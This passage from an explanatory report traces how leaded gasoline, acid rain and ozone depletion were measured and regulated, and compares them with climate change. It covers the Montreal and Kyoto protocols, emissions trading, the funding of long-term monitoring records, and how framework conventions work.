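The results came during a dispute over federal limits on lead in gasoline. In February 1982 the EPA had proposed relaxing the limits, but health experts objected, and in October the agency tightened them. Refiners challenged the new rule, and in 1983 a federal appeals court wrote that the health evidence would have justified banning lead from gasoline entirely.

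Later measurements showed that the policy was working. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, average blood lead fell by 78% between 1978 and 1991, mostly because lead was removed from gasoline and other sources. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that surface water in the North Atlantic downwind of the United States contained more than 150 picomoles of lead per kilogram in the 1970s and between 20 and 40 after the phase-out.

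### Rain over Europe

The European record of acid rain began as farm research. In the late 1940s the Swedish soil scientist Hans Egnér started collecting rain regularly to find out what nutrients it brought to fields. During the 1950s meteorologists in Stockholm, some of whom also worked on the carbon dioxide stations, helped extend his network across much of Europe. Differences between places in the rain measurements showed where the acid was falling, whereas such differences had made the Scandinavian carbon dioxide stations useless for finding a global level.

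In 1967 another Swedish soil scientist, Svante Odén, combined the rain data with lake and river measurements and the paths of air masses. He argued that very acid rain, which in the 1950s had fallen mainly around the Low Countries, had spread to southern Scandinavia, and that much of the sulfur came from Britain and the continent. He published this in a Stockholm newspaper and described it as a chemical war between European countries.

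Sweden took the case to the United Nations environment conference in 1972. Eleven countries then jointly measured sulfur in air and rain, and in 1977 confirmed that it crossed borders in large amounts. Governments later set up a permanent monitoring network, which gave polluting and receiving countries the same data to use in negotiations.

The rain series was messier than Keeling's. Stations opened and closed, and a bird dropping or dust could spoil a month's sample. When scientists at Britain's state electricity company reanalysed the data in the early 1980s, they found a clear increase in acidity at only a minority of stations. Their employer was a major source of sulfur, but their criticism had some merit. The evidence that sulfur travelled between countries was stronger than the evidence on how fast rain had become more acid at any one place.

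### Ozone over Halley Bay

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since 1956, with a ground instrument that infers the ozone layer's thickness from the ultraviolet light reaching it. When the physicist Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, years of readings were still on paper. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how he compared recent values with older ones for an open day, expecting to reassure visitors that spray cans and supersonic aircraft did no harm. Instead he found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

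Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985. Shanklin credits the unbroken record, because with occasional measurements nobody can tell a one-off event from a systematic change. The loss was far larger than the worldwide thinning of about 1% a decade that models had suggested.

An American satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reject the popular story that NASA's computers threw away the low readings as errors and that nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. Both are NASA scientists, and Bhartia worked on the data at the time.

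The satellite's software estimated ozone by comparing its measurements with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure.) The software flagged readings below 180 units as unreliable but kept them. Processing ran about nine months late because computers were slow, so the team first saw the October 1983 data in the middle of 1984.

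The team noticed that many values had been flagged and looked for ground measurements to check them. The South Pole station had reported a normal level of about 300 units because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. Halley's readings would have exposed the mistake, but they were not in the international archive. Correct data from the South Pole arrived in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August. In *What did NASA know?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt tracked down that summary, which supports the team's account.

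Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. The letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone passed it on. Farman, who was less forgiving than Schmidt about the delay, complained in an oral history interview that agencies would spend millions of dollars launching an instrument but would not pay one person to look at the results.

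The satellite became more useful once people knew what to look for. Its maps showed that the hole covered all of Antarctica, and the *New York Times* printed one in November 1985. The picture drew attention much as a focusing event does, although the ozone loss it showed had been growing for years.

Sources disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. UKRI, a British research funder, says the discovery led directly to the treaty, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would otherwise have come five to ten years later. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans to restrict the chemicals were already under way. They doubt that the hole directly influenced the signing, though they think it made the public and politicians much more willing to accept a phase-out. Their view is more cautious and probably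 closer to the truth, since nobody can observe how the negotiations would have gone without the hole.

### Paying for routine measurements

Keeling's record came close to ending several times, and a missed year of measurements usually can't be recovered. In November 1958 money ran so low that his colleague Hans Suess gave up about $10,000 of his own research funds to keep the record going. Congress cut science budgets a few years later, and the analyser broke down in spring 1964, leaving a gap in the record. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support for carbon dioxide monitoring, but backed off after a congressional hearing and embarrassing publicity.

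By 2013 Keeling's son Ralph was running the programme on about $350,000 a year, half its earlier budget, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. He asked the public for donations on Twitter. According to the American Institute of Physics, decades of such funding struggles were over barely $200,000 a year.

Political hostility explains only part of this. Funders like new discoveries, and a continued measurement is by definition something that scientists have done before. Morgan and Keeling (2025), in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, recall that a programme manager once demanded two discoveries a year from the record. They estimate that fewer than 30 people make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Much of the work is calibration, checking instruments against tanks that hold a known amount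 of the gas so that readings from 1958 and today are comparable. (Attempts to track AI capabilities have a similar problem, because the tests keep changing.)

In 2025 the Trump administration moved to defund the Mauna Loa observatory and the wider US greenhouse gas network, as UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (2025) reported. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs both and prepares the calibration gases that laboratories elsewhere depend on. Officials who dislike a record can stop funding it more easily than they can dispute it.

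The series was still running in June 2026, when the monthly average was 431.44 ppm, according to NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*. NOAA has made its own measurements alongside those of Scripps since 1974, so each record can be checked against the other, and an error or budget cut in one programme need not end the series. But both programmes depend on the same site and on NOAA's staff. When lava buried the access road in November 2022, they had to measure from a neighbouring volcano for several months.

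Other measurement series have fared worse. *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors. The network had collected data for about a decade, according to *Trump administration takes aim at crucial ocean monitoring network* (Kovac, 2026). That is roughly when a record of slow change starts to become useful. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) warns that funding decisions also threaten measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it gives off.

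### Shifting baselines and frozen lakes

People tend to take fairly recent conditions as normal and so overlook earlier change, a problem researchers call a shifting baseline. Instrument records help because they preserve the old baseline. Frances Moore and colleagues measured how fast people's baselines shift in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They counted how often people mentioned the weather in more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts about the weather, but the effect faded where similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Posts still became gloomier in uncomfortable temperatures, so people had apparently stopped remarking on the conditions without becoming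 comfortable with them.

The way scientists present a series may offset some of this. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments with 799 participants, inspired partly by Princeton, New Jersey, where residents had lost the tradition of skating on a local lake. Participants saw a graph for a fictional town that showed either its winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both sets of data, then asked how much climate change had affected the town.

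People who saw the lake graph rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, adds that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. Data from real lakes gave similar results.

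The researchers suspected that yes-or-no data make a gradual trend look like a sudden break. In follow-up experiments, they asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern shifted, and in which year the biggest shift came. Those shown yes-or-no data were more likely to see such a point and agreed more closely on when it came. These results support the explanation but don't rule out others, such as an emotional attachment to skating or the fact that a frozen lake is easier to picture than a degree of warming.

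Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion". Both graphs are accurate, but a communicator who chooses the lake graph because it looks more dramatic is relying on a sudden shift that did not happen. A measurement series is valuable largely because it is hard to dispute, and critics could fairly object to this use of one.

Participants in the experiments judged a graph they had just seen, and the researchers left the question of whether people act differently to future work. Moore and colleagues counted what people wrote about the weather, but someone who no longer posts about a hot February may still vote for a carbon tax. Neither study measured votes, support for a particular policy or willingness to pay for one.

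## 1970 to 1990: why lead, ozone and acid rain were governed faster than climate

Leaded gasoline is at best a partial example of a slow harm that governments fixed quickly, though people often cite it as one, along with ozone depletion and acid rain. Drivers somewhere in the world could buy it from 1923 until 2021, and the US government set no legal limit on its lead content until almost fifty years after the 1925 hearing. Only rich countries phased it out quickly once they had started.

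The other two cases took less time. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer, and the US cap on sulfur dioxide came 23 years after Svante Odén's newspaper article on acid rain. On climate, a presidential panel was already discussing carbon dioxide in 1965, but the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, the Kyoto Protocol, was adopted only in 1997, and the United States never ratified it.

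### Lead: a late start and a quick finish

The first US rules on leaded gasoline were meant to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers adopted these devices, which remove other pollutants from exhaust, after Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970. Lead in the fuel stops them from working, so the EPA made retailers offer unleaded gasoline, and new cars needed it from the 1975 model year. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the decline of lead largely to this change, because demand for leaded fuel shrank as people scrapped their old cars.

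The agency also limited lead in gasoline for health reasons. EPA (1973) announced that refineries would have to cut the average across all their gasoline to 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. The agency then postponed the limits until 1979. By the early 1980s the lead in gasoline had fallen by about 80%, both because of the limits and because newer cars had replaced older ones.

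When the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline, nearly the whole refining industry was in favour at first. Several large refiners then changed their minds because they had already paid for equipment that made high-octane fuel with less lead, and weaker limits would have helped competitors who had not. Small refiners still wanted relief, so from late 1982 the EPA let refineries trade the right to use lead. The limit was now 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline. A refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each could sell the right to use the other 20 million grams, and a buyer that made the same amount could then use 1.3 grams per gallon.

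According to Newell and Rogers, letting refiners trade rights and later save unused ones cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, though they think this flexibility probably also led to more violations. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, argues that the savings mattered most because they made it possible for large and small refiners to agree.

Leaded gasoline was disappearing more slowly than the EPA had expected, though makers of lead additives argued that its decline made the rules unnecessary. Leaded fuel cost less at the pump, and about 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded were running on it. EPA (1985) forecast that lead use in 1988 would be 67% higher than the agency had predicted in 1982. The agency therefore cut the limit to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline from July 1985 and 0.1 grams from January 1986.

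*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), written for the agency, used a computer model of the refining industry to compare costs under the old and new limits, and estimated that the new limit would add $608 million in 1986. It put that year's benefits at $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of this came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but the evidence was so new that the agency did not rely on it. The remaining $1.9 billion was still three times the cost. It included $914 million in savings on car maintenance, because leaded fuel corrodes exhaust systems and spark plugs, so motorists alone stood to gain more than refiners would spend.

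The estimate for children's health was only $600 million. Schwartz and colleagues calculated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, saving about $3,500 per child in medical care and remedial teaching. They left out lasting cognitive damage and any benefit to children already below that level. The EPA later reviewed 15 of its economic analyses and found that the recommendation to tighten the lead standard had produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion in net benefits.

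By 1995 leaded fuel made up 0.6% of US gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996), and a ban on selling it for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. Small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

Other countries took much longer. Japan was the first to ban leaded gasoline completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it, including all of Africa, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). That year UNEP brought governments, campaigners and oil companies into a partnership to end its use. The partnership paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, published a study to counter the belief that unleaded fuel damaged engines, and helped African refineries to convert. Sub-Saharan Africa was free of leaded gasoline by 2006.

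The remaining countries took another 15 years. Innospec, the last company making the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's service stations stopped selling leaded gasoline in July 2021. Refiners had known how to make gasoline without lead for decades, so the delay had more to do with money, sellers and weak regulation than with technology.

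### Ozone: from spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules before something removes it. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

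American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how the market changed before the law did. Johnson Wax, a large household products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of them nationwide.

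DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, resisted. It asked for two or three years to settle the science and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline in 1925.

The pressure then eased for several years. Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss dropped from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the public lost interest once CFCs had gone from American spray cans. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam more than offset the fall in sprays. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue, although scientists did not yet agree on the hole's cause.

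According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the United States proposed cuts of 95% in the negotiations that followed, while the European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted a freeze. The compromise, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze that of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use up to a ceiling for ten years before their own cuts began. Members also had to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join.

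A 50% cut was too small to let the ozone layer recover, because CFCs last for decades and would have kept accumulating. But the treaty required members to meet regularly and reconsider the limits. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and rich countries set up a fund, initially $240 million, to help poorer ones switch. India and China joined the treaty after that. The United States then brought its own phase-out forward to the end of 1995.

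Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95%, according to Sunstein, but the ozone layer recovers slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as summarized in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

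Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

A more lasting problem is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only about 0.5% of these chemicals would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude that these industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

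### Acid rain: a cap and a market

Congress argued about acid rain for most of the 1980s, while the Reagan administration called for more research. In 1990 Congress passed a law that limited sulfur dioxide from power plants to about 9 million tons a year, roughly half their 1980 emissions. The limit applied to the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and to nearly all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000, and reached its final level in 2010.

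Each year the government issued every plant permits, most of them free, that each allowed one ton of emissions. Plants could sell permits they did not need or save them for later. If one plant can remove a ton of sulfur for $100 and another only for $500, both gain when the first removes an extra ton and sells its permit to the second for a price in between. Total emissions stay the same. Monitors in the chimneys measured what each plant emitted, and a plant without enough permits paid a fine of $2,000 a ton, far more than a permit cost. *Leading the Charge* treats the trade in lead rights as the breakthrough that prepared the way for this market.

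Power stations emitted about 17 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1980, 11 million in 2000 and 5 million in 2010, although stricter rules in the 2000s account for some of the last drop. Before the law passed, the government forecast that it would cost several billion dollars a year. Most of economists' later estimates were between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Trading explains only part of the low cost. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. Most of the measured benefit came from avoiding deaths, which Congress had hardly discussed. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in, and economists estimated that the deaths avoided were worth far more than the recovery of lakes and forests.

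### Side by side with climate change

The table compares the three cases with climate change. The costs are for the United States, and those for lead and ozone are estimates from the 1980s.

| | Leaded gasoline | Ozone depletion | Acid rain in the US | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | A few additive makers; about 300 US refineries | Fewer than half a dozen major chemical companies | Several hundred power stations, mostly coal-fired | Fossil-fuel companies, farms, factories and households in every country |
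| **Substitutes** | Extra refining and other additives, already in use | Known by the early 1980s, at 5 to 10 times the price | Low-sulfur coal; equipment that cleans exhaust gas | Few cheap ones in 1990; cheap solar and wind power now, but most of the energy system has to change |
| **Cost** | $608 million in 1986 | $21 billion in total | About $1–2 billion a year | Influential estimates in the 1990s put the cost of Kyoto far above its benefit to the US |
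| **Who gains** | Children and motorists in the country that acts | People everywhere; makers of substitutes | People downwind, mostly in the same country | People everywhere, many of them poor or not yet born |
| **How soon harm shows** | Blood lead follows gasoline lead within months; damage to children is hard to see | The hole appeared about 50 years after CFCs came into use | Lakes acidify over years to decades | Warming builds over decades and lasts for centuries |

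Climate change looks harder to govern in nearly every row of the table, so the table cannot show which difference mattered most. Three explanations emphasize different factors.

### National costs and benefits

Sunstein argues that the United States largely determined the outcomes of both the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, and that it based its decisions on its own costs and benefits. The EPA estimated that Montreal would cost the country $21 billion in 1985 dollars and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the cost would have been the same and the benefit $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. Free riding is an obstacle only when a country would lose by acting alone, and the United States would have gained.

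For Kyoto, by contrast, prominent studies in the 1990s projected that the United States would bear the largest costs of any country, while other countries would suffer most of the damage from warming. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries over the same period. The lack of limits for developing countries can hardly explain why the United States responded differently to the two treaties, because the Senate unanimously ratified Montreal, which gave those countries a ten-year delay.

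A shorter version of Sunstein's article appeared with two replies. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein played down how much the two problems differ, relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis and neglected other motives governments may have. The economists Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan thought Sunstein's proposals for a better climate treaty would raise American costs without making the benefits look any larger to Americans. They thought the United States was more likely to act if it saw climate policy as insurance against a catastrophe.

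The figures are also less solid than they look. The analysis counted health effects up to 2165 and used a low discount rate. A higher rate would have reduced such distant benefits to almost nothing. Sunstein does not defend the exact numbers and says that only the perception of costs and benefits mattered. An analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers did help settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration before the treaty, but Americans had given up CFC sprays ten years earlier without any such calculation.

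This explanation fits Europe less well. Ozone loss also threatened British people with skin cancer, and the costs to Britain of halving CFC use were unlikely to exceed the benefits. The British government still held out for weaker limits, and Sunstein himself connects this with its concern for Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's main producer. A government's view of the national interest seems to depend partly on which companies it listens to.

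### Companies that stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe explain the treaty largely through DuPont's commercial position. After the aerosol ban, American CFC producers had too many factories for the remaining demand, and for more than ten years they could not raise prices faster than inflation. European producers kept their spray-can business, and the Americans lost about 20% of the world market.

DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped paying for research on them in the early 1980s, because no customer would buy a more expensive gas while CFCs were legal. The substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, so only a law taking CFCs off the market was missing.

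Two DuPont scientists who began reviewing the evidence in June 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September the company supported international limits. It also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, which would have left its European rivals free to keep selling CFCs. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

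DuPont's managers gave a different account. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's effect on profits during the week it was made. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had in effect made the decision two years earlier. The timing fits both accounts, since the new evidence made regulation more likely as well as more justified.

DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on one of the main substitutes. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, so its commercial interest better explains why it accepted a treaty than how fast the phase-out went.

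Companies' commercial reasons for supporting regulation also depended on earlier regulation. DuPont's CFCs had become unprofitable partly because consumers and governments had turned against aerosol sprays. Large refiners defended the limits on lead only after the limits had made them invest. The acid rain law benefited mining companies with low-sulfur coal and hurt those with high-sulfur coal. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that gain from regulation coalitions of "the green and the greedy". They doubt that climate policy will find conditions as favourable, because its costs fall on a concentrated group. Jehn, in a 2026 overview of the ozone treaty, adds that CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them, while oil companies have little else to sell.

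### Trade restrictions that made joining worthwhile

The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design. He asks why countries with less at stake than the United States joined and kept their promises, when they could have benefited from a restored ozone layer without contributing. According to Jehn's summary, Barrett's answer is that members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. A country outside the treaty would lose its supply of CFCs and its customers for refrigerators.

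To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that phasing out CFCs costs each of ten similar countries 6, and that each phase-out gives every country, including the one that acts, a benefit of 1. If all ten join, each gains 4, which is 10 in benefits minus 6 in costs. But joining adds only 1 to a country's own benefit and costs it 6, so each country does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 1 in trade for every member.

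| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, free trade | Payoff from staying out, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

With the restrictions, joining is worthwhile for a country once six others have joined, and after every country has joined, none gains by leaving. But no country wants to be first, so the protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The fund also helped. If it pays half of a poor country's cost, joining becomes worthwhile for that country after three others have joined.

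The example leaves out what members lose by not trading with outsiders. If they also lose 1 for each outsider, a country wants to join only after eight others have. Trade restrictions therefore work best when the banned trade matters much more to outsiders than to members. Restrictions suited CFCs because few countries made them and few products contained them. Almost everything countries trade takes fossil fuel to make or move, so a similar rule for carbon would cover most world trade and hurt members badly.

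The example also shows how Barrett's and Sunstein's explanations fit together. A country that gains 7 at home from a phase-out that costs 6 will act without any treaty, which is how Sunstein describes the American position. Barrett's mechanism is needed for the other countries. But its separate effect is hard to measure, because members rarely had to carry out the threat for it to work, and because India and China joined after an offer of money as well as the threat.

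### How much three successes can prove

Three cases are too few to tell this many explanations apart, especially when people remember them because they went well. The cases are also not independent, since the market in sulfur permits built on the market in lead rights.

Comparisons between chemicals are more informative, because some hold the treaty constant while one or two other things change. Methyl bromide, a poison that farmers use to sterilize soil, came under the Montreal Protocol with the same trade rules and fund. The treaty was well designed, but a small, well-organized group of American farmers lobbied hard against losing the chemical, and members widened the exemptions from essential uses to any case in which a ban would cause "significant market disruption". According to Jehn, this delayed the phase-out by years, although research had already indicated that there would be no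 such disruption.

Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but the Montreal Protocol does not control it. It comes mainly from agriculture, so regulators would have to deal with millions of farms and a powerful lobby.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the opposite case. They replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The members of the Montreal Protocol still agreed to phase them down, in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The 2022 assessment estimated that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments limited these gases, which came from a few chemical companies that could sell substitutes, but did not limit an ozone-depleting gas with scattered sources. This suggests that the number of producers and the availability of substitutes matter more than whether a gas harms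 the ozone layer or the climate. But the HFC agreement also drew on nearly thirty years of working institutions, which negotiators in 1987 did not have.

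## 1979 to 2005: framework conventions followed by protocols

The institutions that later dealt with HFCs began with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention did not limit any chemicals. Governments had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, so they promised to share data and research and planned further talks.

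The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and creates permanent bodies. It leaves specific limits to later treaties called protocols, such as the Montreal Protocol. Governments have taken the same approach to acid rain, climate change and tobacco, with very different results.

### From general duties to numbers

A framework convention starts with a broad goal and duties that few governments would refuse, such as monitoring the problem, adopting some kind of national policy and reporting on both. It sets up a secretariat, which is a permanent staff that collects the reports and prepares meetings, and a conference of the parties, where all member governments meet regularly. Usually it also sets up committees that advise the conference on science.

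Once enough governments want firmer limits, they negotiate a protocol. Each country decides separately whether to ratify it, and it takes effect when a set number have ratified. A country can therefore belong to the convention and stay out of the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto. The protocol's members review its limits at their meetings and can tighten them.

A protocol needs few institutions of its own. While governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) suggested in *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996) that a new agreement could use the climate convention's staff, committees and reporting system, and that the convention's conference could also serve as the protocol's meeting. Kyoto followed this plan.

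### How long binding limits took

| Convention | Adopted | First binding numerical limits on the harm | Wait | Limits took legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Air pollution** | November 1979 | July 1985, on sulfur | 5 years 8 months | 1987 |
| **Ozone layer** | March 1985 | September 1987, on CFCs and halons | 2 years 6 months | 1989 |
| **Climate** | May 1992 | December 1997, on greenhouse gases | 5 years 7 months | 2005 |
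| **Tobacco** | May 2003 | None on sales or smoking | More than 23 years so far | – |

Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the air pollution convention, but they disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so the convention provided for monitoring and research instead of cuts. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, credit this research with helping to convince governments that they needed to act. The 1985 protocol required its members to cut sulfur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. A second sulfur protocol in 1994 replaced the flat 30% with a separate target for each country, taking into account the amount of acid that soils and lakes could absorb.

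The climate convention set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Some governments had wanted binding targets, while others preferred "pledge and review", in which each country announces its own plans and the others examine them. As a compromise, the convention required members to submit national reports and to review at their first conference whether these commitments were adequate. At that conference, in 1995, members decided that the commitments were inadequate and began the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol.

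The tobacco convention fits the pattern least well because the original treaty already contained many specific duties. Health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack within three years of joining, and countries must ban tobacco advertising within five years, as far as their constitutions allow. Members adopted its only protocol, which deals with smuggling, in 2012, and it took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

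### Why the design suits slow harms

A framework convention requires little of the governments that join it, so they can join while the science is still unsettled. This helps most with risks that develop slowly, because proof may take decades. Members then pay for shared measurements, which make it harder for any of them to deny the problem later.

Bodansky and Diringer add that governments accept binding limits only once they trust the institution that oversees those limits, and that institutions earn this trust through their track record. One of their examples is the European human rights court, which governments agreed to create in 1950. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments, and many governments still rejected its authority. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

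The design also lets members tighten a first limit that proves too weak. The ozone treaty has an unusually strong procedure for this. If members cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the rich and the developing members. The new limits bind every member without further ratification.

### How it can stall

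The climate convention has no such procedure. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take nearly all substantive decisions by consensus, which lets a few countries block what almost everyone else wants. In Copenhagen in 2009, heads of government negotiated an accord on emissions, but objections from Venezuela, Sudan, Bolivia and a few others kept the conference from adopting it.

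Governments can also spend years on procedure. By 2010 the members of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol had passed more than 350 decisions on matters such as reporting, finance and trading rules, while talks on a second round of binding targets had stalled. People at these meetings see steady and possibly real progress on such matters, but not on emissions.

A weak first step may also change nothing. Many members of the 1985 sulfur protocol were already on course for the 30% cut it required. In 2005, the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested whether the protocol had reduced emissions, adjusting for the fact that countries chose whether to join. They found that members' emissions had fallen substantially but detected no effect from the protocol itself.

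### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialized countries that together amounted to cutting emissions about 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Before it could take effect, 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialized countries that accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for more than a third of those emissions, had rejected the protocol, so it could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it only in late 2004.

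The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was easy to escape. A country that emitted 100 million tons too much had to make up 130 million tons in the next period, but each country negotiated its own next target and could decline one. Canada, which was far above its limit, left the protocol. Japan and Russia stayed but refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that contained those targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

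Bodansky and Diringer mainly blame the many key countries that had made no serious effort at home or would not accept significant international commitments. They suggest that Kyoto may also have moved to binding targets too quickly, before members had learned to trust the system. The ozone case is evidence against this second explanation, because its negotiators moved from a convention to binding limits in less than half the time. Kyoto's scope may be a better explanation. The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and added others later, whereas Kyoto covered six gases or groups of gases and nearly every sector of the economy from the start. Kyoto also set targets for rich countries but not for developing ones, and that division hardly changed as China's emissions overtook America's.

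### National pledges and the American exit

The Paris Agreement of 2015 returned to something close to the pledge-and-review approach that governments had passed over in the 1990s. Each country must submit a national pledge every five years, make each pledge more ambitious than the last, and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged. This brought in nearly every country, including China, India and the United States, but it left each to decide how much to do.

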